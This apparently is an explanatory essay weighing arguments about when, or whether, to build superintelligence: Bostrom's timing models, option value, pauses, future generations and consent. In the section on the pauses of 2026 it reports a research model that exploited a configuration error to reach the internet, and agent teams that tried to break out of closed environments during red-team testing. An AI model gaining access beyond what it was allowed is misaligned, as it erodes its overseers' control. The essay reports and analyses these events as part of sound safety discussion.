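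Bostrom's models give a failed launch no value because they assume it kills everyone, which may also be wrong. He points out that a superintelligence with the wrong aims might leave some people alive. The acceptable chance of building such a system could then be even higher, plausibly as high as 100% on his assumptions. A LessWrong reader raised the opposite possibility, that a few powerful people might use AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If half of all failures led to 1,400 years of life as bad as present life is good, the highest acceptable risk for launching at once would fall from 97% to 65%.

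The sharpest exchange was about the 97% figure. In a footnote, Bostrom says that we could read the risk more generally as the expected share of the population that dies. A commenter pointed out that if a launch were certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% 1,400 years each, the average would still be 42 years, so by this measure it would be better than never launching. The commenter thought that almost everyone would find this horrifying, and that a 97% chance of killing everyone was worse, because it would probably leave nobody to carry on.

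Bostrom replied that the simple model is meant to show only that life expectancy would rise, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He said it leaves out fairness and the lower value people may place on years added to an already long life. He also thought there might be a moral difference between killing people chosen by lottery and allowing technology to advance, even if both led to the same number of deaths.

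The commenter wasn't satisfied, because the later models also allow high risks. If the risk that a launch kills everyone starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, people following the timing formula would launch after almost nine years, when the risk is 32%. Their life expectancy would be 774 years despite that risk.

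## Building now, building later and never building

Bostrom's 97% limit applies only if people have to choose between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. His slogan, "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", also describes a world in which superintelligence never arrives. Many people who urge caution instead say "not yet". To answer them, a supporter of superintelligence has to show that building it later would be worse than building it now.

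### What cautious people are asking for

Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after what would presumably be a very long delay, and that they suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help. They sound as though they want people never to build it, and Bostrom notes that they propose a treaty of unlimited duration, but such a treaty lasts only until somebody ends it. In their online answer, Yudkowsky and Soares contrast rushing ahead with "taking the time to do the job properly". Yudkowsky says he hoped for several years to create AI as quickly as possible, before he recognised that making it safe would take extra work.

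In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports building it. Over 50,000 people signed the statement, according to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Hardin (2026) gives the full text in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*.

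The signatories disagree about what they signed. The AI researcher Stuart Russell called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause proposed in 2023. The historian Yuval Noah Harari said superintelligence was completely unnecessary, whereas the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio spoke of what people must do to advance towards it safely. The wording allows all these readings because a ban with conditions lasts until people meet them, which may never happen. The reversed argument is a fair challenge to Harari but not to Bengio, who already wants a safe superintelligence.

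In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In a passage that Reece (2026) quotes, they wrote that society may need "the option to buy time". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but they didn't ask anyone to stop or pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

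In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and argued that companies should slow down now. He wrote that slowing down doesn't mean halting training or technical progress, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

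On the same day as that second essay, the heads of OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up human control. They rejected only that way of building it, since they would let the limits rise as safeguards improved.

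Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate an international slowdown (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. This is still a proposal to build later, since he aims to prevent extremely dangerous systems until people know with high confidence how to build them safely.

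### What it is worth to keep a choice open

Option value is what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, explained why it matters for irreversible choices. Suppose a company wants to build in a wild valley. Nobody can restore the valley after that, but the company can still build if it waits a year. If people will know more about the valley's value by then, comparing today's average costs and benefits is biased towards building, because it leaves out the chance to use the new information.

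We can apply the same reasoning to superintelligence with some invented values. Suppose a safe superintelligence is worth 100, the world as it is now is worth 10, and a catastrophe is worth 0. A system that developers built today would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. Building it now is then worth:

0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80

Never building it is worth 10, so if these were the only options, the reversed argument would win easily.

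Now suppose developers could wait for a perfect test, which would tell them whether their system was safe. There is an 80% chance that it would pass, and they would launch it. If it failed, they would leave it switched off, and the world would stay as it is:

0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 10 = 82

This is 2 more than building now, before subtracting the value lost by waiting. Waiting for the test is better only if that loss is less than 2.

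The result changes if developers could later repair a system that failed the test. Suppose the repaired system would be worth 90, slightly less than one that was safe from the beginning:

0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 90 = 98

A delay is now worthwhile if it costs less than 18. The next table repeats the calculation for higher risks.

| | 20% risk | 50% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 80 | 50 | 10 |
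| Never build | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait for the test, no repair possible | 82 minus the cost of delay | 55 minus the cost of delay | 19 minus the cost of delay |
| Wait for the test, then repair if necessary | 98 minus the cost of delay | 95 minus the cost of delay | 91 minus the cost of delay |

If the risk of catastrophe is 90%, roughly MIRI's figure, building now is no better than never building. At lower risks, building now is better than never building, but waiting may be better still. The fact that a catastrophe can't be reversed is therefore a reason to wait only while the losses from delay are small enough.

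Most of the benefit of waiting comes from the repair, because a test that only stops a dangerous launch leaves people with the present world, which is worth just 10 on this scale. The case for "not yet" is therefore much stronger for someone who believes researchers can eventually make superintelligence safe. Someone who thinks they never will is arguing for "never", and has to defend the present world against the reversed argument.

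Real tests also make mistakes. If the test caught only half of the dangerous systems, the benefit of waiting would halve, from 2 to 1 without repair and from 18 to 9 with it. False alarms can be worse. If the test caught every dangerous system but also failed 5% of the safe ones, and developers permanently abandoned every system that failed, waiting would be worth 78.4, less than building now, even with no loss from the delay itself.

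The argument from option value also assumes that people learn something while they wait. Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the systems of that year couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people much. He compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn far more from current systems, so a slowdown would now be useful.

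Lifland agrees that time is valuable but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He doubts anyone is just a year or two from knowing how to align a superintelligence, even if AI speeds up the research. The two therefore disagree about how long people would have to wait for something like the test in the example, and more would be lost in a longer wait.

### The people who die while others wait

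Supporters of superintelligence can also appeal to irreversibility, because many patients, unlike the valley, will be gone by next year. If a superintelligence launched now would save a woman with six months to live, then for her a two-year delay is the same as never building it.

We can use the example to compare the two irreversible losses. Suppose the only harm from delay is that some people die before the launch, at Bostrom's rate of 2.5% a year. At a 20% risk, waiting for the test is better than building now if the wait is less than about 13 months. If developers can repair a failed system, the limit is about nine years. At a 50% risk, the limits are nearly five years without a repair and about thirty with one. Amodei's extra year or two is well within the limits with a repair. Whether Lifland's "many years" is too long depends on how dangerous he thinks a launch today would be.

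Bostrom's death rate probably overstates how many people would die during a short delay. He chose it to match an average of 40 remaining years of life, but most of those people's deaths would come decades from now. The 170,000 deaths a day that he cites amount to about 0.75% of the world's population each year. At that rate, the 13-month limit would become more than three years.

These limits depend on counting every death as an equal loss. Someone who thinks the end of humanity is worse than the same number of separate deaths would accept a longer delay, and a dying patient might accept none. The earlier formula for the best delay makes similar assumptions, but it assumes that safety improves gradually instead of depending on a single test.

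### How a pause can go wrong

The calculation assumes that a pause ends once people have what they need from it. Bostrom lists many ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could turn out differently.

A short pause might become a permanent ban, or people might keep extending it without ever deciding to make it permanent. Bostrom compares the repeated extensions to someone who plans to swim, finds the water cold and puts it off to another day, then does the same on the next visit. Endless postponement could also happen without weakness of will. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they may always prefer to wait a few more decades, by which time similar people will have replaced them. Bostrom thinks competition among developers would probably prevent endless postponement, but he is more worried about a single dominant developer or an international body with broad discretion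 over the timing.

In the example, if building now carries a 20% risk, a repair is available and there is no other harm from delay, waiting is worth 98 if the pause ends and 10 if it never does. Waiting is then better than building now if the chance of a permanent ban is below about 20%. If no repair is possible, that chance has to be below 3%. But someone who puts the danger of building now at 50% and expects a repair could accept a pause that was more likely than not to become permanent.

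Nobody has a reliable figure for that chance. Grace thinks a society that stopped would probably not stay stopped for an extremely long time. The scientists who put off some genetic experiments in 1974 resumed them the following year. But they could agree on safeguards fairly quickly, and they weren't waiting for a consensus about something nobody had built. The conditions for lifting a ban also matter. If a ban expires on a fixed date, its supporters have to act to renew it, whereas under the October 2025 statement, its opponents would have to win over most scientists and the public before it could be lifted.

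A pause might also move the work elsewhere. If careful developers stopped, less careful companies or states could continue, perhaps in secret, or a national security exemption could push the work into the military. In the example, a launch by careless developers with a 40% risk is worth only 60, so a pause that led to one would be worse than letting the careful developers go ahead at a 20% risk.

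Another danger is a sudden jump when the pause ends. Suppose a government bans the training of more powerful systems for ten years, while engineers keep developing better chips and more efficient methods. When the ban ends, developers could use ten years of improvements at once, and the world wouldn't have had the chance to adapt to the systems in between. In a more extreme case, people might by then be able to build dangerous systems on home computers, and no government could control them.

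A government could prevent the jump by also restricting chips and research on better methods, and Bostrom says that Yudkowsky and Soares want a ban that covers both. But a wider ban needs more policing. Bostrom fears that strong enforcement could lead towards totalitarian rule. He also fears that a strict global ban is the kind most likely to become permanent, because nobody anywhere could continue the work. A looser ban would reduce these dangers but make it easier for work to move elsewhere.

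Attempts to pause can also backfire. If people pause too early and learn little, they may refuse to pause later, when it would help more. If campaigners call for a pause and nothing terrible happens without one, people may stop listening to them. Campaigns could also make governments more aware of AI's strategic importance and intensify the race.

Bostrom finds a pause by the leading developer more attractive than one that governments impose. A company that is six months ahead could use those months for extra safety work, and the pause would end naturally when a competitor caught up. But the leading companies are close together, so such a pause would be short. He also thinks the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited period, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle.

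Bostrom presents these failures as possibilities and doesn't give probabilities for them. Hansson's warning about lists of possibilities applies here too, since one could also list ways a rushed launch could go wrong. Bostrom himself mentions that calls for a pause could do some good even if they failed, for example by attracting money for safety research. His list is most useful as a set of faults to avoid when designing a pause.

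### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that, during the pause, teams of AI agents tried to break out of the company's closed environments and found previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used data compression tool. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its security and resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

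This is a small example of option value. OpenAI kept the option to continue, learned about weaknesses it could repair, and then continued. It also shows that a company can end a pause while it still has serious worries about its systems. But OpenAI decided for itself when it had done enough. The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had separately reported weaknesses in its systems, and they said they had not verified the fixes.

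Qatar Day's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training to Strengthen Safety Measures* (2026) reports that at the end of November, Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, and that it might wait longer if its safeguards didn't improve enough. OpenAI's pause is stronger evidence that companies resume work after stopping, because Anthropic's delay was still going on at the beginning of December. Anthropic had also decided in advance to limit the delay, and it had strong commercial reasons not to wait indefinitely. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, notes that it had raised $81 billion on the stock market less than two weeks before the postponement.

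Such delays may not slow AI development much. Lifland estimates that postponing this training by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue, though he says his model probably underestimates the effect a little. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using newly trained frontier models to help develop their successors. If Anthropic kept to this wait while AI research became automated, Lifland expects full automation would come about two weeks later. Amodei has suggested a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland thinks would delay full automation by about two months. These estimates come from one group's forecasting model and could be far off.

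The company pauses are weak evidence about whether governments could end an international ban. OpenAI could resume as soon as its leaders decided to, while ending a ban made by treaty might require dozens of governments to agree. A company that pauses loses customers and investors to its rivals, but under a global ban nobody would fall behind. A twenty-year ban would also create agencies and industries that depended on it, which an 11-day pause is too short to do.

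The pauses also can't show whether a long ban would lead to secret projects or a sudden jump. Nobody needs a secret project to get around a two-week pause, and engineers can't store up many improvements in that time.

The companies' experience helps to explain why some of their leaders want common rules. The heads of OpenAI wrote that the September pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, although both would do better if they cooperated. Each company gains by continuing while its rivals pause, and loses by pausing while they continue. An agreement that no party could leave on its own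 would solve this problem, but that restriction would also make the agreement harder to end.

So far, the difficulty has been getting an international slowdown started. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, writes that President Trump rejected the idea after Amodei's September essay, and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the essay an attempt to hold back China's AI. Amodei says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, which is an objection to a pause that some countries would ignore. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party took part. His answer would show whether he worries that a pause would fail or believes it would be bad even if it worked.

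### Saving lives without superintelligence

"If nobody builds it, everyone dies" is also true only if nothing else could save the people who are now dying. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest medical research, narrower AI and brain preservation as alternatives. Some signatories of the October 2025 statement also want AI tools for medicine. According to Hardin, leading figures are calling for controllable tools that solve specific problems in health, energy and education.

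These alternatives make delay less harmful by improving life without superintelligence. Suppose they raised the value of the present world from 10 to 30 in the earlier example. Building now at a risk of 20% would still be worth 80, but waiting for the test, with no possibility of repair, would be worth 86 instead of 82. People could then accept a delay that reduced this value by up to 6 instead of 2. Never building superintelligence would be worth only 30, and the alternatives would have to raise the value of the present world above 80 to make it better than building now at this risk. Modest medical progress could therefore justify waiting longer, but not giving up superintelligence altogether.

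Yudkowsky and Soares think sick and dying people very likely have a better chance of survival if humanity turns back from building superintelligence. They compare building it to jumping off a cliff to escape high altitude when there may be another path down the mountain. Their conclusion follows from their forecast that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, since even a small chance of a cure from ordinary research would then be better. A patient who put the danger at 20% and was confident that a safe superintelligence would cure them in time would need much better evidence for the alternatives before preferring them.

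Gene therapy and cancer vaccines can help some of these patients, but people cured of one disease can still get the others that come with age. Narrower AI might speed up the research. Bostrom doubts that AI short of superintelligence would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments have to pass long clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. But cures from a superintelligence would face the same trials unless it could predict the results very reliably or governments let people skip them. Superintelligence may therefore not speed up cures by as much as its greater intelligence would suggest.

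It is also unclear how narrow an AI can be and still cure ageing. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins doesn't need to understand politics or write software. A system that chose its own research questions, designed experiments and ran a laboratory would need much broader skills, and might be close to what opponents of superintelligence want to prevent. Patients would lose little from a ban on superintelligence if medicine needs only the first kind of system, but more if it needs the second. Regulators would then have to decide how much general ability to allow.

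Under OpenAI's proposed limits, developers could use systems somewhat more capable than people while waiting to build ones far beyond human understanding. The company suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. A model that predicts text better will often be more capable, but perplexity doesn't directly measure whether the model can cure a disease or escape human control. OpenAI therefore also wants to use other evaluations, and to require developers to show that they can reliably monitor a model before they go beyond the first limit.

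Brain preservation, such as the cryonics that Bostrom's readers raised, could help people who die before anyone finds a cure. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI able to make people immortal could almost surely also restore someone from a properly preserved brain. If they are right, deaths during the delay need not be permanent, and one of the strongest reasons for hurrying becomes much weaker.

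Nobody has yet revived a preserved human brain, few people sign up for preservation, and no amount of intelligence could restore memories that the process had destroyed. A supporter of superintelligence can reasonably say that patients shouldn't have to rely on preservation. But a patient who relied on it would risk only their own chance of a longer life, whereas launching a superintelligence to save them would put everyone else at risk too.

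## Future people, consent and risks imposed on others

A superintelligence that killed everyone would also prevent the birth of everyone who might have lived later. Those people could outnumber us so heavily that counting them moves the best launch date by decades. Philosophers disagree about whether to count them, but even someone who ignores them has to explain what gives anyone the right to risk the lives of the eight billion people already alive.

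### What a second of delay costs

Bostrom wrote one of the best-known arguments for counting future people. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he argues that an advanced civilisation could use the energy that stars now waste to support an enormous number of happy lives, so every year before people settle space is a year without those lives.

To estimate the loss, Bostrom assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. If each of them lived for a century, a century's delay would mean 10²³ fewer possible lives. A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, so that is about 32 trillion lives lost for each second of delay. Bostrom cautiously puts the figure at more than ten trillion.

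He gives a far larger figure for people who exist as computer simulations. Machinery around one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and he estimates that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷, so each star could run 10²⁵ minds and the supercluster 10³⁸. That works out to about 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second of delay. He rounds this up generously to 10²⁹, but his argument depends only on the number being huge.

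These figures favour reducing the risk of extinction over speed, even though bringing space settlement forward by one second would add trillions of lives. A delay removes only a small part of a future that could last for billions of years, whereas extinction removes all of it. If the future would last a billion years, cutting the risk of extinction from 10% to 9% adds 10 million years on average, so it is worth a delay of about that length. Bostrom's figure, a delay of over 10 million years for one percentage point, follows if the future is longer than a billion years. By the same arithmetic, a year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by one ten-millionth of a percentage point.

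He concludes that utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, should try to make extinction less likely rather than speed up technology. The same applies to anyone who gives every life full weight, regardless of how many other lives there are or how far in the future it is.

The argument for delay is weaker if humanity's future is short. If humanity faced a constant 0.1% chance of extinction every year, it would last another 1,000 years on average, and reducing the risk from superintelligence by one percentage point would justify only about ten years of delay. The case for a much longer delay therefore assumes that the yearly risk eventually becomes very small. Supporters of superintelligence can say that superintelligence is the most likely way to achieve this. On an impersonal view, which also counts people who may exist later, that is a good reason to build it eventually but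 gives little reason to hurry.

### The best launch date for humanity

Bostrom mentions a simple model that Binder published in 2021, which we can use to work out when "eventually" would be. In the model, the aim is for humanity to survive. Something other than AI may wipe people out while they wait, and the superintelligence may wipe them out when they launch it. If the launch goes well, both dangers end for good.

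Suppose that other causes have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, that a launch today would carry a 20% risk, and that safety work reduces this risk by 10% a year. These inputs are assumptions, and nobody has measured any of them. A year's wait would lower the risk from 20% to 18%, a gain of two percentage points, and would cost less than a tenth of a point in danger from other causes. So people should wait. As in Bostrom's timing model, they should launch when the gain from waiting longer only just covers the cost:

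*r* × *p* = *h* × (1 − *p*), which gives *p* = *h* / (*h* + *r*)

Here *p* is the risk at launch and *r* is the rate of safety progress (0.105, as in Bostrom's formula). The hazard rate, *h*, is the chance per year that other causes end humanity, given survival so far. If *h* is 0.001, *p* is about 0.9%, and a risk that starts at 20% takes about 29 years to fall that far.

For people now alive, the same starting risk and safety progress led to a launch after eight months, at a risk of about 19%. The two formulas are almost identical, but the answers differ because Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of existing people die each year, 25 times the rate assumed here for humanity. Humanity can wait longer because new people replace those who die.

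| | Launch after 8 months | Launch after 29 years |
|---|---|---|
| Risk from AI at launch | 19% | 0.9% |
| Chance that humanity survives | 81% | 96% |
| Average remaining life of people now alive | 1,121 years | 692 years |

The last row uses Bostrom's assumption that people would live for 1,400 years after a successful launch. Its values fall steeply because, at his death rate, more than half of the people now alive would die during the 29 years. At the present rate of 170,000 deaths a day, the total would be about 1.8 billion. Binder's model gives those deaths no weight, as long as somebody survives.

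How long to wait depends heavily on the assumed danger from other causes. If that danger were 1% a year, people should launch after about eight years, at a risk of 8.7%. Ord's estimates for risks other than AI add up to roughly 7% per century, or 0.07% a year, which would lengthen the wait to about 32 years. The two views differ most when safety progress is slow. If safety work reduced the risk by only 1% a year, someone aiming at humanity's survival should wait 79 years, while someone counting only existing people should launch at once.

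### Whether people who don't exist yet count

Many people who leave out future people start from the idea that a harm needs a victim. On this view, a woman who dies at forty has lost something, but a child who is never conceived has lost nothing because there is no such child. Decker applies this idea to extinction in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He calls extinction "simply the shuffling up of deaths which were already going to happen", and concludes that people should develop advanced AI even at a substantial risk of extinction.

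His argument proves too much, because it also makes curing ageing much less urgent. If it hardly matters when a death happens, it hardly matters whether a woman dies of old age next year or in a thousand years. Someone who holds a person-affecting view, which counts only people who already exist, does better to say that early death is terrible for the person who dies, and that extinction is terrible because all of us would die early.

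We would also find it hard to name anyone in the distant future who would benefit from caution. In Greaves's example, helping an old lady across the road changes which children strangers conceive. Whether superintelligence arrives would change the identities of nearly all future children. Bostrom noted in 2003 that our choices typically determine which future people exist, without making any particular person better or worse off. Decker adds that people born into a world without superintelligence would refuse to trade that world for a gamble, but that they would never have existed if history had gone even slightly differently.

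The numbers are another reason to resist the impersonal view. Everyone alive today amounts to less than one ten-trillionth of 10²³ possible people, so on this view all of us together barely matter. That may seem no more humane than saying our descendants don't matter.

Bostrom has also defended the person-affecting view as closer to how societies make decisions. He told readers of his 2026 paper that voters and governments usually give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, and spend much less on storing nuclear waste and preventing climate change than on the present population. His critics replied that governments do plan to contain nuclear waste for centuries. They also argued that most politicians would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if everyone lived happily and nobody died early.

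The infertility example is persuasive, and it shows that existing people want humanity to go on. A person-affecting view can include that wish, because the people who have it already exist. But the example doesn't show that people would count 10²³ possible descendants equally with themselves.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström complains that Bostrom leaves out future generations. Bostrom weighs people's concern for their children against their concern for their parents, but he includes only relatives who are alive now. Häggström also cares about future generations, and there is no opposing concern to weigh against that one.

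Wanting humanity to survive can greatly lengthen the best delay before launching superintelligence, even if that wish is no stronger than self-interest. Suppose each person valued humanity's survival as much as 1,400 more years of their own life. If the risk from launching started at 20% and fell by 10% a year, and nothing else threatened extinction, the best delay for existing people would rise from eight months to about seven years. The risk at launch would then be about 9.5%, about half what it would be if they cared only about their own lifespan.

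Bostrom argued in 2003 that someone who counted only existing people should put more emphasis on speed, and should weigh deaths from old age against the danger of a catastrophe. His 2026 paper works out that argument in detail. Even so, Häggström writes that the paper shocked people who knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of preventing extinction. Bostrom had planned to analyse the impersonal view as well, but put that off for future work "which might never get done".

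Häggström suspects that this lets Bostrom present a case for haste and then tell critics that he was only exploring one moral view. The suspicion has some basis, because the paper presents its comparison with heart surgery as the right one for everybody, not only for people who accept that view. But exploring a moral view without endorsing it is normal in philosophy, and Bostrom had published the opposite case long before.

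Häggström has been uneasy about the opposite case too. In 2013 Bostrom wrote that lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times the value of a million lives. The arithmetic is right if 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in future, since a hundred-millionth of 10¹⁶ is 100 million. Häggström wrote in 2016 that he would hate to see politicians take the claim literally. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), he calls future lives an impractical detour in the argument about AI. Even a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone now alive means 8,000 expected deaths, and he thinks the real risk is far higher.

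### Asking the people at risk

Häggström asks you to imagine riding in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge starts to lift ahead. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was about to release the model GPT-5, and points out that the driver, unlike Altman, asked the people he would put at risk.

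The taxi passengers, like players of Russian roulette, stand to gain almost nothing. Häggström acknowledges that a new AI model could do far more good than saving five minutes, but he thinks the greater number of lives at stake matters more. That may be true of GPT-5, but it is less clear for a superintelligence that might cure ageing. If the passengers were all dying and the hospital was across the bridge, some of them might want the driver to jump, but he would still have to ask them.

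Aaronson calls the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept from continued AI development their "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would be more likely extinct than alive after 35 releases. People also tolerate different amounts of risk. If Aaronson accepts 2% and his neighbour accepts only one in a million, a launch with a 2% risk would wrong his neighbour even though Aaronson accepts it, unless something other than his approval justifies it.

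Medicine relies on informed consent, which means that doctors explain the risks and the patient decides. Häggström accepts that this rule fits large technologies badly. If everyone had a veto, one person could stop any project that affected the whole world, and most of the technical progress that made people richer would never have happened. Without a veto, individuals can't opt out, so Hansson thinks we shouldn't call the result informed consent.

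Häggström asks for democratic consent instead. In 2025 he wanted elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it. In his 2026 reply to Bostrom, he calls consent from "a solid majority of the world's population" a reasonable requirement and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

Answering a similar complaint from another reader, Bostrom said that the heart patient makes the final decision, but somebody can still work out the odds to help them decide, and the odds are the same whoever ought to decide. This is a fair defence of writing the paper, but it wouldn't justify a company launching a superintelligence because the paper's calculations favoured it. A surgeon wrongs a competent patient by operating after they have refused, even if the operation was a good bet.

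Most people can be asked whether they consent to building superintelligence. That weakens the comparison a supporter might draw between humanity and an unconscious patient, on whom doctors operate without waiting for permission. There is no worldwide election, and anything like one would be very hard to organise, but governments could put the question to their own voters and negotiate based on the answers.

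Majority consent also has problems. Sixty per cent of the world could vote to risk the lives of the other forty per cent. Young children can't vote, although under Bostrom's timing formula they have the most to gain from waiting. Voters would also have to decide while experts put the danger anywhere from about 1% to over 90%. This uncertainty is a less serious problem than it sounds, because patients can agree to experimental treatments with unknown odds, provided their doctors admit the odds are unknown.

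### The patients who did not agree to wait

Supporters of superintelligence can reverse the argument from consent:

1. Nobody may expose people to a serious risk of death without their consent.
2. Launching superintelligence would expose everyone to such a risk, and not everyone has consented.
3. Delaying superintelligence would expose the old and the sick to such a risk, and not all of them have consented.
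4. So nobody may launch superintelligence, and nobody may delay it.

This rule forbids every option, as the strong precautionary principle does. Häggström's majority requirement avoids this problem only if a failed vote means waiting. He needs a reason to treat waiting as the default, since a supporter of development could equally propose that it continue until a solid majority votes to stop it.

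One possible reason is that line 3 misuses the word "expose". Many philosophers distinguish between doing harm and allowing it. Poisoning a neighbour's soup does harm, while failing to bring soup to a starving neighbour allows it. Both may be wrong, but poisoning usually seems worse. On this view, a failed launch would kill people, whereas heart disease or cancer would kill those who die during a delay.

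The distinction works well for a company deciding what to do with its own system. It works less well for a government deciding whether to ban one:

| | If it goes ahead | If it holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A company deciding whether to launch | It endangers everyone | It fails to help the sick |
| A government deciding whether to impose a ban | It stops others from helping the sick | It fails to protect everyone |

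A ban on superintelligence is an act, and blocking a rescue seems worse than failing to attempt one. Someone who holds back a lifeguard while a swimmer drowns can't avoid blame by saying that the water killed the swimmer. Supporters of superintelligence can therefore use the distinction between doing and allowing harm against a ban, just as opponents use it against a launch.

However, it is sometimes permissible to block a rescue that would endanger others. A police officer who stops an ambulance from driving across a crowded playground delays the patient's treatment, but if the patient dies, few people would say that the officer killed them. The patient has a strong claim to help, but not to help that endangers the children. If a launch endangers people who have refused the risk, a government that stops it resembles the police officer more than the person holding back the lifeguard.

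The comparison is imperfect because the children gain nothing from the ambulance, whereas a launch would also give most of the people it endangers a chance of a longer life. That makes imposing the risk easier to justify than if only the sick stood to gain. But it doesn't settle whether imposing it is justified for a healthy person who has considered the offer and doesn't want it.

Consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, reject the distinction between doing and allowing. For them, a death from a failed launch is as bad as an equally early death because a cure came too late. They can still value consent, because people who fear that others will gamble with their lives are likely to be anxious and distrustful. But they mainly ask how many people gain or lose, and by how much, so they still face the choice between eight months and 29 years. Consequentialists who count future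 people should generally side with Häggström on waiting, and those who don't may side with Bostrom.

A non-consequentialist might treat killing as worse than letting die by a fixed factor. In Bostrom's simplest comparison, a successful launch gives the average person 1,360 extra years, and a failed one takes away the 40 they would have had. If each year lost through killing counts ten times as much, the highest acceptable risk for an immediate launch falls from 97% to 77%. The limit falls to 25% with a factor of a hundred and 3% with a factor of a thousand. The extra weight on killing therefore has to be very large to rule out the risks that many researchers consider likely.

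Other non-consequentialists think that nobody may endanger a person's life in this way without consent, whatever the benefits. Decker calls this hypocritical, because we endanger other people whenever we drive to work, or meet a friend while we have flu. He adds that anyone who starts discussing which risks are small enough to impose has become a consequentialist.

That doesn't follow. A rule can permit tiny risks and forbid large ones even when the large ones would bring greater benefits, which a consequentialist rule wouldn't do. Driving also differs from a launch in that drivers impose similar risks on one another, most people benefit from roads, and elected governments set speed limits and take licences away from dangerous drivers. If these features make driving acceptable, they support something like Häggström's demand for collective consent, and they explain why a company that decided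 alone would be doing something different from a commuter.

The sick and the old might still have a special claim to be heard. Bostrom asks whether people with less life ahead of them count as worse off and so deserve extra weight. He imagines a boy of 10 and a man of 20 with the same genetic disease, which will kill them both at 30. One dose of a treatment would let either live to 50. Bostrom doubts that the boy has a stronger claim merely because he has lived fewer years. Their claims seem equal, or perhaps the man's is stronger because he will die sooner. If that is right, having already lived a long time doesn't weaken an old person's claim to a cure.

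People in poor countries may have a similar claim. Bostrom argues that although they are younger on average, their lives are short enough that they have fewer years left than people in rich countries, so their youth doesn't make them better able to wait. A vote limited to the countries that build AI would exclude many of them, whichever way they wanted to vote.

An outvoted patient who hoped superintelligence would find a cure would lose that chance but keep every other treatment, and could campaign for another vote. An outvoted opponent would lose everything if the launch failed, including the chance to vote again. This is a reason to require a larger majority for launching than for waiting, but it is not a reason to ignore the patients, some of whom would die before the next vote.

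### What the public wants

Decker believes that everyone alive would accept some risk of death for a chance of immortality. Häggström believes that the average person, asked what risk of an AI catastrophe they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, would most likely answer with an obscenity. Neither gives survey evidence for his guess. Decker's only support is that people accept small risks every day for lesser pleasures, which is weak evidence that they would accept a 20% risk that also fell on their children.

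An advocate of a quick launch could reply that people who refuse the offer misunderstand their own interests. Häggström calls this paternalism. He doesn't reject all paternalism, but he does reject taking a 95% risk of killing everyone to give them much longer lives.

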